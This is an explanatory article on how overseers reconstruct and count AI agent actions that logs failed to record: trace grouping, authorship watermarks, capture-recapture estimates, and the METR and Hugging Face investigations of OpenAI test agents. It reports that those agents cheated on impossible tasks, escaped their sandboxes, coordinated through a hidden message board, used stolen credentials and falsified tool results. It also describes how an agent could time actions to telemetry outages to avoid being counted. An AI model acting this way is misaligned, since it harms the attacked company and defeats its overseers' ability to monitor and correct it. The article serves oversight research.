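They compared grouping by trace, grouping by the best of three time windows (5 seconds, 30 seconds or 2 minutes), and a hybrid that merges traces and sessions by time, user, agent and tool. Recall is the share of a delegation's events that the method recovers. The table gives median recall, with the 5th percentile in brackets. Ambiguity is the median number of different groupings consistent with the log, so 1 is ideal.

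| Workflow | Measure | Trace | Time window | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads | Recall | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) |
| | Ambiguity | 1 | 169 | 1,543 |
| Several agents | Recall | 1 (0.50) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| | Ambiguity | 1 | 10,856 | 107,718 |
| Retries | Recall | 0.04 (0.03) | 1 (0.68) | 1 (1) |
| | Ambiguity | 1 | 130 | 1,107 |

Grouping by trace gives a single answer, but for parallel reads it typically recovers 6% of the job. A typical delegation in that workflow was split into 35 disconnected pieces, or 55 with retries. In the workflow with several agents, each delegation happened to produce one connected trace, so trace grouping did well at the median. Mishra and Sharad attribute this to how they set up the simulation.

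The hybrid's perfect recall is weak evidence that it groups events accurately. Recall doesn't penalize including other jobs' actions, so a method that put every event in the log into one group would also score 1. Mishra and Sharad don't report precision, the share of events in each group that belong there, so their study doesn't show how often these methods would attribute one job's actions to another. The high ambiguity suggests that this could happen often.

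The paper's own solution attaches a delegation identifier to each action as it passes through a gateway. This design guarantees perfect recall and an ambiguity of 1, but only for actions that go through the gateway. That share was set at 80% in the simulation.

### Who wrote the surviving text?

Sometimes no log survives, only a document that several agents wrote together. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, which builds a record of authorship into the text itself.

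A language model writes by scoring every possible next token (a word or part of one) and choosing among those with high scores. Under implicit execution tracing, each agent has a secret key that slightly raises some scores and lowers others, in a pattern that also depends on the preceding text. A reader wouldn't notice the effect in any one sentence, but over a long text, tokens with raised scores appear more often than they otherwise would.

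An auditor who holds all the keys can test for this. Number the tokens in a stretch of text from 1 to $w$, and let $x_j(a)$ measure how well token $j$ fits agent $a$'s key. The auditor averages these values over the stretch, called a window:

$$\text{fit}(a) = \frac{x_1(a) + x_2(a) + \cdots + x_w(a)}{w}.$$

The average should be positive for the agent that wrote the passage and near zero for any other agent. The auditor looks for places where the best-fitting key's lead over the others changes, treats them as boundaries between authors, and assigns each segment to the agent whose key fits best. Nian and colleagues used windows of 64 tokens. Shorter windows are noisier, and longer ones blur the boundaries.

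Nian and colleagues tested the method on conversations among four to six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. It assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Language models that divided up the text without keys assigned 19% to 32% correctly. Two older watermarking methods, adapted to give each agent its own key, reached 74% to 84%. Much of the accuracy therefore comes simply from giving each agent a key.

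A second experiment used failed runs from the Who&When benchmark, in which a model has to name the agent that caused the failure. With intact transcripts containing the hidden signals, the model was right in 33% to 54% of cases, depending on how the experimenters prompted it. They then replaced every agent's name with the same generic one. Without the signals, accuracy fell to between 0 and 4.17%, which was almost inevitable because the transcripts no longer contained names to choose from. When they first used the signals to restore the agents' identities, accuracy was 21.51% to 24.45%.

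*Auditable Agents*, whose lead author also led this work, describes the last result as "agent-level attribution" under full identity removal. The accuracy figures of more than 80% and less than 25% come from different tasks on different data, although this wording makes them sound like a drop in accuracy at identifying authors. The fair comparison for the lower figure is the 33% to 54% accuracy with intact transcripts.

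Rewriting the text weakens the signal. Translating it into Chinese and back lowered token accuracy by about five percentage points, even though the experimenters gave the method the true boundaries between authors. The method also assumes every agent applies its key honestly, and Nian and colleagues did not test it against agents that suppress or forge the signal.

The method's main limitation is that it recovers who wrote text, not which external actions occurred. If an agent deletes a file without writing about it, there is no text to test. If it writes "I deleted the file", the signal shows which agent wrote the sentence but not whether the file is gone. Nian and colleagues add that the method can't repair an altered record or check whether an agent followed a policy. It also recovers only the order in which authors appear in the final text, which may not match who communicated with whom.

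*AgentMark* (2026) puts the signal in an agent's choice of behaviors instead of its wording. It allows for logs that are missing steps or cut off early, but its purpose is still to verify where the behavior came from, using the steps that remain.

### Deleting steps from a trace

*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) tests how well attacks on different agents can be linked to the same campaign after tool calls are randomly deleted from the logs. The score is the probability that a method ranks a pair of sessions from one campaign above an unrelated pair, so guessing would score 0.5. The score fell from 0.818 with complete logs to 0.792 with 30% of tool calls deleted and 0.757 with half deleted. Hiding the prompts but keeping every tool call lowered it to 0.784, a larger drop than deleting 30% of the tool calls caused.

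That is a small loss, but the task suits incomplete logs because two sessions can still resemble each other when half of their events are gone, and the method doesn't have to identify the deleted events. The deletions were also random, and an attacker who removed the most revealing entries would probably cause a larger loss.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) comes closer to reconstructing actions. It describes a test in which a model sees only an agent's report of its own work and must rebuild the log as a sequence of action types. The score compares how many actions of each type appear in the reconstruction and in the true log. It ignores order and detail, so a reconstruction with the right number of each type would get full marks even if it named the wrong files or put deletions before a backup that actually came first.

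*Trace2Eval* (2026) instead uses the recorded tool calls to reconstruct the files and software the agent was working with. It replays the calls in the rebuilt workspace, compares the results with the recorded ones, and repairs the workspace where they differ. Replaying fixed calls avoids the difficulty Gruber and Hilgert had when they reran an agent, because the agent makes no new choices.

A perfect replay score doesn't show that the log was complete. Suppose an unlogged action created a file halfway through the run and a later logged call read it. The repair process could put that file in the starting workspace, and the replay would then match every recorded result. A perfect score also doesn't establish what was in files that no logged call accessed.

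These tests cover finding the source of a value, locating a mistake, noticing alterations, grouping actions into jobs, linking related attacks and identifying authors. None of them hides particular tool calls and scores a reader on naming the missing tools, their arguments and their order. Ramírez and Geffner hid most of each plan, but they scored whether the method found the goal, not the hidden steps. The tests also don't include an agent that chose which of its actions to keep out of the log. Some uses of reconstruction require only the number of missing actions. Theodoro estimated this number from the overlap between several incomplete records, a method called capture-recapture.

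## How can overseers estimate how many actions no log recorded?

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between incomplete samples to estimate the size of a population that nobody can count directly. Biologists developed the method to count animals. Suppose a biologist catches 10 turtles in a lake, marks them and lets them go. A week later she catches 15, and 5 of them have marks. A third of the second catch is marked, so the 10 marked turtles are probably about a third of the population, and the lake holds about 30. Laplace had already estimated the population of France in an equivalent way, from the number of births in the country and the ratio of births to inhabitants in a sample of communities, according to *Introduction to the handbook* (2005).

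For an agent run, actions take the place of turtles, and two incomplete logs take the place of the two catches.

### The two-log formula

Let $A$ and $B$ be the numbers of actions in the two logs, $M$ the number that appear in both, and $N$ the unknown total. If the logs lose entries independently, the second log contains the same share of the first log's actions as of all actions:

$$\frac{M}{A} = \frac{B}{N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = \frac{A \times B}{M}.$$

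Suppose one log has 80 actions, the other has 70, and 56 appear in both. The second log contains 56 of the first log's 80 actions, or 70%. If its 70 actions are also 70% of all the agent's actions, the agent took 100. Together the logs contain 80 + 70 − 56 = 94 different actions, so an estimated 6 appear in neither. Multiplying the 24 actions found only in the first log by the 14 found only in the second, then dividing by the 56 in both, also gives 6.

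*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* applies this formula to two lists of deaths and gives four conditions for using it. The lists must be independent, the matching between them must be accurate, everyone must have the same chance of appearing in a given list, and nobody may enter or leave the population during the count. The last condition holds automatically for the dead and for a finished agent run, since no more actions can occur, but any of the other three can fail.

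### Logs that fail together

Suppose the agent took 100 actions and the logs again have 80 and 70 entries, but they now share 65 because the same outages affect both. The formula gives 80 × 70 / 65, or about 86. The logs together contain 85 different actions, so the overseer would conclude that about one is missing when 15 are.

Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *On some pitfalls of the log-linear modeling framework for capture-recapture studies*, write the formula with an explicit dependence factor. Let $\phi$ be the probability that the second log records an action the first log recorded, divided by the probability that it records an action the first log missed. Then

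$$N = A + \phi \, \frac{(B - M) \times A}{M}.$$

In the example, the second log has 65 of the 80 actions in the first log (81%) but only 5 of the 20 that the first log missed (25%). So $\phi$ is 3.25, and the formula correctly gives a total of 100. But the overseer doesn't know that the first log missed 20 actions, so they can't calculate $\phi$. With $\phi = 1$ the total is 86, and with $\phi = 10$ it is about 142. Zhang and colleagues point out that every feasible value of $\phi$ fits the observed counts equally well.

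Logs can be dependent even if they never break down at the same time. Suppose that 100 actions are easy to record and 100 are hard, and that each log independently records 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each log then has 120 entries, and they share 81 + 9 = 90. The formula gives 160, but the true total is 200.

This error disappears if one of the logs is equally likely to record every action. In disease surveillance, researchers can arrange this by testing a random sample drawn from a register of the whole population. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) note in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* that the two-list formula is then valid however unrepresentative the other list is. An overseer has no register of an agent's actions to sample from, but could choose some sessions at random beforehand and record those completely.

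### What a third log can and can't settle

The overseer needs a third log to test whether the first two are dependent, and even then the test is only partial. In the example where the first two logs share 65 entries, suppose a third log contains 60% of the actions, whether or not the other logs have them. Of its 60 entries, 39 are in both of the first two logs, 9 only in the first, 3 only in the second, and 9 in neither. Within these 60, the second log has 39 of the 48 actions that the first recorded (81%) but only 3 of the 12 that it missed (25%), so the overseer can see that the two logs tend to miss the same actions.

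The third record also allows a better estimate. The overseer can merge the two dependent logs into one list of 85 actions and compare it with the 60 actions in the third record. The two lists share 51 actions, so the estimated total is 85 × 60 / 51 = 100, which is correct.

But this works only because the third record contains the same share of the actions the other logs lost as of the actions they kept. Suppose it has only 3 of the 15 lost actions instead of 9. It then has 54 entries, and the estimate is 85 × 54 / 51 = 90. The overseer would think 2 actions are missing from all three records, but the real number is 12. A run with 90 actions could have produced the same counts, so the overseer can't distinguish the two cases by analyzing the records.

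However many logs overseers compare, they can't observe how many actions every log missed. The usual approach for three logs assumes that the association between two of them is the same whether or not the third recorded the action. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, stress that data can't test this kind of assumption. From the same four lists of civilian deaths in the Kosovo war, they estimated 9,691 deaths under one assumption and 16,941 under another, though the second figure had a very wide margin of error. They recommend giving no estimate if nobody can justify an assumption from how the lists were made.

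A large dataset doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) used three lists of problem drug users in England, from treatment, arrest and probation records, which together named 192,551 people. Four statistical models fitted the lists perfectly, but their estimates of the total number of users ranged from 288,000 to 927,000, and their confidence intervals did not overlap.

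Jones and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to referrals. If the probation service sends someone for treatment, that person's presence in both lists doesn't help estimate how many people are in neither. Agent logs can have the same problem. If a gateway copies its entries into a second database, the two will overlap almost perfectly, and the formula will put the number of missing actions near zero.

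### Testing the estimate on agent logs

Theodoro applied capture-recapture to agent logs in five studies with methods fixed in advance. The fifth, a live experiment, is the main test. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions, one through a gateway and the other through a direct connection. Both sent their tool calls to the same service, which kept a complete ledger for scoring the estimates. An action was any tool call that changed data or sent something out.

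These actions left three incomplete records. Two were telemetry (data that software sends out about its own operation): the programs' reports of their own calls and the receiving servers' access logs. The third was the end-state record, which consisted of the final data and the messages sent.

Each telemetry log reached storage through its own relay. In the main condition, both relays went down together for 15 to 45 seconds of a roughly two-minute run. The programs discarded reports they couldn't deliver after several attempts, and the access-log relay skipped lines written while it was down. The outage didn't affect the end-state record, whose gaps came from later steps that overwrote or undid earlier ones.

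The estimator that Theodoro named in advance merges the two telemetry logs into one list and compares it with the end state, as in the three-record example above:

$$\text{missing from all records} = \frac{(\text{only in telemetry}) \times (\text{only in end state})}{\text{in both}}.$$

The estimator also gives a 95% interval, a range meant to contain the true total in 95% of runs. The criterion required only that the experiment show, allowing for chance, that the interval contains the true total in at least 90% of runs. After a pilot, Theodoro predicted that the estimator would not meet this criterion.

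The interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 usable runs, or 97%. The runs had 316 to 353 actions, and the median error was 3.9 actions. In seven of the eight failures the interval ended 1 to 5 actions too low, and in the eighth it started 9 too high. The method also did not count missing actions where there were none. In 57 of 58 usable runs without outages, the estimate was exactly right. In the other run, the program returned no estimate because of a software fault that Theodoro later fixed.

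### Why the end-state record made the difference

With only the two telemetry logs, the interval contained the true count in just 10 of the same 277 runs, and the estimate was 54 actions too low on average. The logs lost an average of 19% and 30% of actions. If they had failed independently, about 6% of actions would have been missing from both logs, but because their relays went down together, about 17% were. The surviving entries overlapped heavily, so the formula added almost nothing for the actions lost in the outage.

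The end-state record had larger gaps than either telemetry log, but for a different reason. In an average run of about 332 actions, it showed about 60% of the actions that telemetry had recorded, plus 33 that were missing from both telemetry logs. If those 33 were also 60% of the actions missing from both logs, the total missing was about 55, of which 22 left no record anywhere. The true averages were 56 missing from both logs and 23 with no record anywhere.

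The choice of records mattered much more than the statistical refinements. A simpler textbook version of the formula, also comparing merged telemetry with the end state, had almost the same typical error (4.0 actions). Its interval was narrower and contained the true count in 250 runs, 19 fewer than the refined interval. Most of the refined interval's other successes were due to the end-state record. Theodoro deliberately made both relays fail at once, so two telemetry logs with separate points of failure might do better.

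Theodoro's scheduling of the sessions also helped make the end state a fair sample of the lost actions. The end state showed 44% of actions from the first fifth of a session but 81% from the last fifth, because later steps often overwrite earlier ones. The sessions started at different times over 100 seconds, so each outage hit some near the beginning and others near the end. Theodoro calculates that if an outage removed exactly the first fifth of every session, the estimate would be too low by about a third of the number of actions lost. This could happen if all the agents started work at the same time, such as nine o'clock.

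### The 23 excluded runs

Theodoro planned 300 runs in the main condition and excluded 23 under rules fixed beforehand, mostly because a program made a call more than a quarter of a second late. If all 23 count as failures, the success rate is 269 of 300, or 90%, with a confidence interval from 86% to 93%. Counted that way, the experiment doesn't show that the method met the criterion.

The evidence suggests that the runs were excluded because of problems with the laptop that ran the experiment, not because they had the worst losses, which would be a serious problem. According to the laptop's power log, most of the excluded runs took place near times when it went to sleep or was on battery. Some runs without outages also failed the same checks during the battery period. Twenty of the 23 excluded runs left complete records, and the interval contained the true count in 19 of them. With all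 23 included and the other three counted as failures, the interval contained the true count in 288 of 300 runs, or 96%. Theodoro calculated this figure after seeing the results, so it can't replace the planned test, but it makes it unlikely that the exclusions produced the good result.

The runs also reused sessions, which is a less obvious weakness. Each run drew 24 sessions from one of three pools of 72, with about 100 runs per pool, so the 277 runs provide less information than 277 independent ones would. The result would still meet the criterion if the runs were equivalent to about 68 independent ones. Theodoro's best estimate is about 95, but the data can't rule out fewer than 40.

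### Six conditions

The first four studies used complete logs from agents working through queues of tickets, and Theodoro simulated losses afterwards. Theodoro uses these studies and the live experiment to derive six conditions for relying on the estimate. The percentages below are the share of runs in which the 95% interval contained the true count. Runs are simulated unless otherwise stated.

1. No trusted counter is available. If one numbers every action, its last number is the total and there is nothing to estimate. The service in the live experiment could have supplied such a count, but Theodoro withheld it to represent outside systems whose logs an overseer can't get.
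2. The overseer can match records exactly. Matching records by what the action did gave 89% on tickets about customers and orders and 40% on infrastructure tickets. Exact identifiers gave 95% on both. Without them, an overseer can mistake two similar actions for one action recorded twice, which distorts the overlap.
3. At least two logs list each action on every route, and no log loses a batch as a unit. When the logs recorded each batch script as a single call, the success rate was 76%. When they listed the actions inside but lost all of a script's entries together, it was 47%, compared with 95% when they lost entries one at a time.
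4. One record is of a different kind from the others. In the live experiment, the end-state record met this condition.
5. That record shows the same share of what the other logs lose together as of everything else. Theodoro made losses 20% more likely for actions that the end state couldn't show. The success rate fell to 19% in one set of simulations and 25% in another, and the intervals became only slightly wider.
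6. The interval allows for losses in blocks. When 12 consecutive actions disappeared together, an ordinary interval succeeded 57% of the time. A wider one raised this to 95%, but it was 2.5 to 3 times as wide.

Overseers can't tell from the estimate alone whether a condition has failed. For example, the estimator indicated missing actions in 99.5% of simulated runs with unlisted batch actions, but it also did so in every run without a batch tool.

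Theodoro argues that overseers should check the conditions by reviewing how the system is built. This is reasonable for the first four, but the fifth is much harder to check because it also depends on what the agent did during an outage. An agent that wanted to hide an action could take it while telemetry was down and then reverse the visible result. The live experiment had no adversary, and the earlier studies included only one weak prompt asking agents to cause an undercount.

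An overseer who doubts the fifth condition can report a wider range instead of assuming that it holds exactly. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020) show how to do this in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, by limiting how strong the dependence can be. In the first example, the formula gave 6 missing actions. If the overseer accepts that dependence could raise the true number to as many as 12, the total is between 100 and 106, before allowing for chance.

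Theodoro tried a related method on the live data after seeing the results. It allowed the number of missing actions to be up to 1.5 times the formula's figure, and its intervals succeeded in 271 of 277 runs. They averaged about 40 actions wide, compared with 33 for the planned method.

### Simpler ways to count

The simplest estimate is the size of the logs' union, the number of different actions that appear in at least one log. If entries are matched accurately across logs, this estimate can't be too high. In the live experiment, it was 23 actions too low on average and exactly right in only 2 of the 277 runs.

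Another method counts missing sequence numbers. If the surviving requests are numbered 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8, then 3, 6 and 7 are missing. Losing request 9 would leave no gap, so Theodoro's version adds an estimate for requests lost at the end. It also has to estimate how many of the missing requests were actions, since some only read data. This method's interval contained the true count in 34 of the 277 runs, and its estimate was 21 actions too low on average.

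The capture-recapture estimate was closer to the truth than the gap count in 223 runs and closer than the union in 261. The comparison with the gap count is partly unfair because the gap count didn't use the end-state record. Capture-recapture was still closer than the larger of the gap count and the union in 219 runs.

The simulations, which used a numbered gateway log, show when each method is preferable. The table gives the share of simulated runs in which each method's interval contained the true count.

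| Simulated loss | Capture-recapture | Sequence numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Entries lost one at a time | 95% | 94% |
| 20% more loss for actions the end state can't show | 25% | 95% |
| Losses in blocks of 12 actions | 57% | 0% |
| All three logs share a loss rate that varies by session | 19% | 48% |
| 5% of actions bypass the gateway | 93% | 0.2% |

When entries disappeared one at a time, the sequence method also gave narrower intervals, averaging 26 actions wide instead of 39. It is the better choice if every action gets a number and losses are scattered, but it misses any action that bypasses the counter.

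Capture-recapture also helps less when few actions are missing. In a third live condition, the relays had separate outages and one program stopped partway through. Only 2.9% of actions were missing from every record, and the union was exact in 18 of 51 usable runs. Capture-recapture was closer than the union in 25 runs and tied with it in 15.

### What the estimate can't provide

The result is only the number of missing actions, not what they were. Six missing actions could be six edits to a draft, or five edits and an upload of customer data. An overseer could apply the formula to uploads alone, but small counts make it very unstable. If one log has three uploads, the other has two, and they share one, the formula estimates six uploads in total. If they share two, it estimates three, and if they share none, it divides by zero.

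The live experiment also didn't count actions that only read data. An end-state record usually can't show that an agent opened a confidential file, so the record the estimate relied on would help little in counting such reads.

Finally, the estimate covers only actions that had some chance of appearing in the records. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions through its ordinary tools and another 40 through a side channel that no log covers and that leaves no trace in the end state. The logs and their overlap would be the same without those 40 actions, so the estimate is still about 100. Collecting more entries from the same logs would narrow the interval around 100 without moving it closer to 140.

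## What did investigators recover after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two of its models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to exploit a specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own container (a sealed-off software environment) without direct internet access. Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw didn't lead to the flag, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They discovered one another through a shared software-package repository, pooled what they learned and found a way onto the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

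Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on July 16 without identifying the attacker. According to OpenAI's later technical report, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on July 19 and connected it to the break-in the next day. It then let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, study how the agents had behaved. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and METR published the team's report on August 26.

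The team had no ground truth, unlike the experimenters in the controlled tests, but it measured how much of the record it was missing. This makes the case a useful test of reconstruction from inside a company.

### What OpenAI handed over

METR's team worked mainly from two sources, both from OpenAI. One was a copy of the repository cache the agents had used as a message board, where each message was the name of a directory. An early message, "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", came from an agent that had concluded its assigned flaw was useless and wanted suggestions. The agents started their messages with "zz", probably because their usual tool for reading the cache listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so the messages appeared at the top.

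The copy had about 20 million entries, and 1.2 million of them began with "zz". Most of those 1.2 million were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. The team identified 5,855 files, decoded 4,489 of them, and counted about 63,000 ordinary messages. It also worked with an OpenAI researcher to examine the other 18.8 million entries, which did not look like deliberate communication.

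The other source was transcripts, including the agents' full reasoning. OpenAI searched for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems, and supplied about 80 transcripts at first and then about 200 more. For the third visit, it used a simpler rule and provided the ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to 13 that contained the message board's address followed by "zz". This added 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had, bringing the total to about 1,300. The simpler rule is better for an outside investigator because a search for signs of an intrusion misses any that the searcher didn't think to look for.

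Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. The team could not search OpenAI's systems itself and had to request what it wanted. It also could not question the research model, which had driven most of the attack.

### Tracing messages to the agents that wrote them

The transcripts alone could not show how many others were missing, but the message board offered a check. If an agent posted a message, its transcript should contain the tool call that did so. A message with no matching tool call therefore suggests that a transcript, or part of one, is missing. The team's test had three steps:

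1. Draw 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out file fragments, which would otherwise have dominated the sample.
2. Have an AI agent search every transcript for the tool call that wrote each message, trying other approaches if the first search failed.
3. Use the share it found to estimate how much of the board's activity the transcripts cover.

This uses the same reasoning as capture-recapture, with the board as the second list.

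The team first applied the test to the set of about 285 transcripts. Of the 100 sampled messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the search found the writers of 3. Because the sample is so small, this result is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then searched more thoroughly and found the writers of 6 of the same 15. It also drew a new sample of 2,000 messages, narrowed it to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those to their writers.

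So the transcripts OpenAI had assembled by looking for the attack did not include the authors of most messages about it. The share they did include was probably slightly higher than 25%, because a search can miss matches, as the difference between 3 and 6 shows.

METR's team warned in its second draft that it might be missing important events. OpenAI then invited the team back and gave it the larger set. The team repeated the test with 100 new messages from July 7 to 13.

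| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the exact tool call | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a container reset had erased that period | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the tool call, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found an agent whose script probably sent the message | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

The rows add up to 101. METR writes that six messages, not seven, could be traced to an agent but not to an exact action, so the table probably includes one message twice. This is most likely the one that a background script sent about three and a half hours after its author's transcript ended.

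METR concludes that the agents in the final set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts record a bit over 90% of it. The second figure is lower because an agent can be in the set while part of its transcript is missing. Both figures have some sampling error. Finding an author for 99 of 100 sampled messages is compatible with a true share as low as about 95%, so the sample alone doesn't quite support "well over 95%". Finding the exact action for 93 is compatible with a true share of about 86% to 97%.

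The test also covers only activity on the board. OpenAI selected the final transcripts by searching for the board's address. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would therefore be missing from both sources, and the test would not reveal it. A sample of the attacker's actions from Hugging Face's records would have better tested coverage of the attack, but the team worked only with data from OpenAI.

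### How the larger set changed the account

After its first visit, METR's team said it couldn't draw confident conclusions. It had started with about 150,000 board entries and received the full 1.2 million late on the last day. After the second visit, it understood the types of messages and much of the agents' reasoning, but it still didn't know how sophisticated their coordination had been.

The messages are hard to understand on their own. The team had transcripts from nearly all the agents that wrote them, so it could follow a message from its writer to its readers and see what the readers did next. For example, the team learned that "PHASEONE" was part of an agent's name, not a stage of a joint project as it had assumed. That agent had handed over its work to a successor with the same task and a larger budget, and the successor sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents sampled at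 random, 9 had received work from the successor, either directly or through other agents.

In the final account, about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents organized long projects, and some gave up their own chances of passing so that others could learn from the result. Someone reading only the first set of transcripts would have seen pieces of this but could not have told whether hundreds of agents were working together or just posting in the same place.

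### Rebuilding the missing timestamps

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Because hundreds of agents were working in parallel, the missing times made it hard to tell which agent had acted first. OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct the times within the limits of the investigation.

METR's team noticed that agents often saw the current time while doing something else, such as running a command that printed the date or receiving a reply from a website that included it. The team wrote a program to find these clock readings and discard any that conflicted with the order of the transcript or with its start and end times. In some cases it also used the creation time of an agent's first post on the board.

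The program spaced steps evenly between two readings to estimate when each one happened. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:10 at step 120, the program would place step 110 at 10:05. But if step 105 was a command that ran for nine minutes, step 110 really happened after 10:09, and the estimate is more than four minutes too early. The program timed steps before the first reading and after the last by either continuing the pace of nearby steps or using the transcript's approximate start or end time.

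The team tested this by hiding one clock reading at a time, estimating it from the surrounding ones and comparing the estimate with the actual reading. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds. About 90% of estimates were within a minute and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

These results make the method look better than it is. The test could use a reading only if there were others nearby on both sides, and readings tend to occur in clusters. An agent that checked the clock repeatedly within a few minutes would supply several easy cases, while a six-hour stretch without readings would supply none. The method has the least information in these long stretches and at the beginnings and ends of transcripts.

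OpenAI looked up the exact times of 20 actions as a small independent check. The program's 10 clock readings were correct to within seconds, and its 10 estimates between readings to within a few minutes. METR still expects some times in sparse stretches to be off by hours.

Timing errors of a few minutes don't affect the main sequence of events, which took days. They matter more for working out which agent did something first. In METR's account, one agent announced a technique that many others copied, but three other agents seem to have used something similar earlier. METR is not sure why the earlier versions didn't spread, possibly because the reconstructed times are wrong. A classifier also flagged an event that appeared to have happened before the message board existed. METR suspects that the transcript was out of order, the time was far off, or the classifier misclassified the event.

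### What was still missing

Containers sometimes crashed and restarted, which erased an agent's recent activity from both its transcript and its memory, but its posts stayed on the board. One agent noted in its reasoning that it could see messages it had written but did not remember sending. METR estimates, using a method that didn't involve tracing messages, that resets erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. The initial calculation gave 7.5%, which METR considers too high, but OpenAI redacted the reasons, so readers can't check the adjustment.

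Some transcripts also stop too early, and METR doesn't know how many. Besides the message from the background script, it found two that agents had posted after their transcripts ended, one half an hour later and the other two hours later.

Agents also communicated in places that the copy of the board didn't cover, including at least one other part of the same repository. They shared files through an outside service and Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication within the repository. METR's findings are consistent with this, though it didn't investigate the figure carefully. METR says only that messages sent outside the repository were probably a small minority.

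As far as METR could tell, the falsified tool results in about 7% of the transcripts were all small tests.

The board might have changed before OpenAI copied it on July 20. By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to the systems running the repository, which probably made it fairly easy to delete messages. METR's team saw agents try to edit or delete messages earlier in the month, but never saw one succeed. The team thinks significant changes are unlikely because the agents had little reason to make them. However, it had no transcripts from July 19, when deletion would have been easiest, so it could not check that period.

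METR's team received only one transcript from before July 7. Agents had used an earlier message board in the same repository, but OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the software on July 6, which wiped the messages. OpenAI's report says the company preserved the old system's storage, but the team received none of the board's contents.

### Errors by the AI analysts

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using an estimated $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. They ran 12 searches over the full set of transcripts, each for one type of behavior, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. The model picked out relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the top-rated passages and some random ones, and wrote up their findings. The results came to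 well over a thousand pages.

METR reports several errors. An analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned 10 cases, but only 3 to 6 were real. The first search for deception missed the falsified tool results, and even the later search designed to find them missed several cases the team knew about.

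Some of the analysis agents' errors were in judgment. One agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to propose a change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made it look like routine diagnostics. The analysis agent that wrote up this episode didn't make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and worries that its summaries made the agents' reasoning look better than it was or exaggerated how impressive their coordination was.

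GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. METR's team didn't catch the model lying in its analysis, but isn't confident that they would have noticed. The team adds that reading the transcripts might have made the model more inclined to collude with other agents.

METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but there was too much material to read by hand in the time available. The errors weaken some findings more than others. An analysis agent also traced the messages, but each match it reports points to a particular tool call that a person can look up. Findings that something rarely happened, such as METR's finding that agents seldom reasoned about hiding from humans, are harder to check because a missed case leaves nothing to look up. METR says its searches can't rule out much clearer examples of such reasoning, especially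 if there were only a few. It also can't rule out subtler falsification than the tests it found, or that a small part of the activity came from other models.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face initially did not know who had attacked it. In its first account, on July 16, the company said it had used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. It had already tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack code, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

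This produced a timeline and a list of the credentials the attacker had touched, but not the attacker's identity. Hugging Face suggested that the model was either a commercial model tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an unrestricted open-weight model. It was mainly an internal OpenAI research model that had escaped from a test. Plan recognition can fail in the same way, when the true explanation is not among the candidates considered.

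Identifying the attacker required records from both companies. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. It also said its investigation had found the same account and the address of OpenAI's package repository.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27, gives a fuller timeline. Schneier (2026) quotes its summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The agents had taken over an outside code sandbox and used it as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox, and these were the main evidence. It matched them to shell commands and to records from its own platform. The agents had encrypted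 many of their commands, but GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of them. The summary reports about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13.

These are only the actions that Hugging Face recovered, and the summary gives no estimate of how many it missed. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), an animated replay of the timeline, shows activity spiking on the third day, July 11. This supports METR's account, in which the message board was busiest on the same day. The two reconstructions relied on largely separate evidence, since Hugging Face's logs didn't come from OpenAI.

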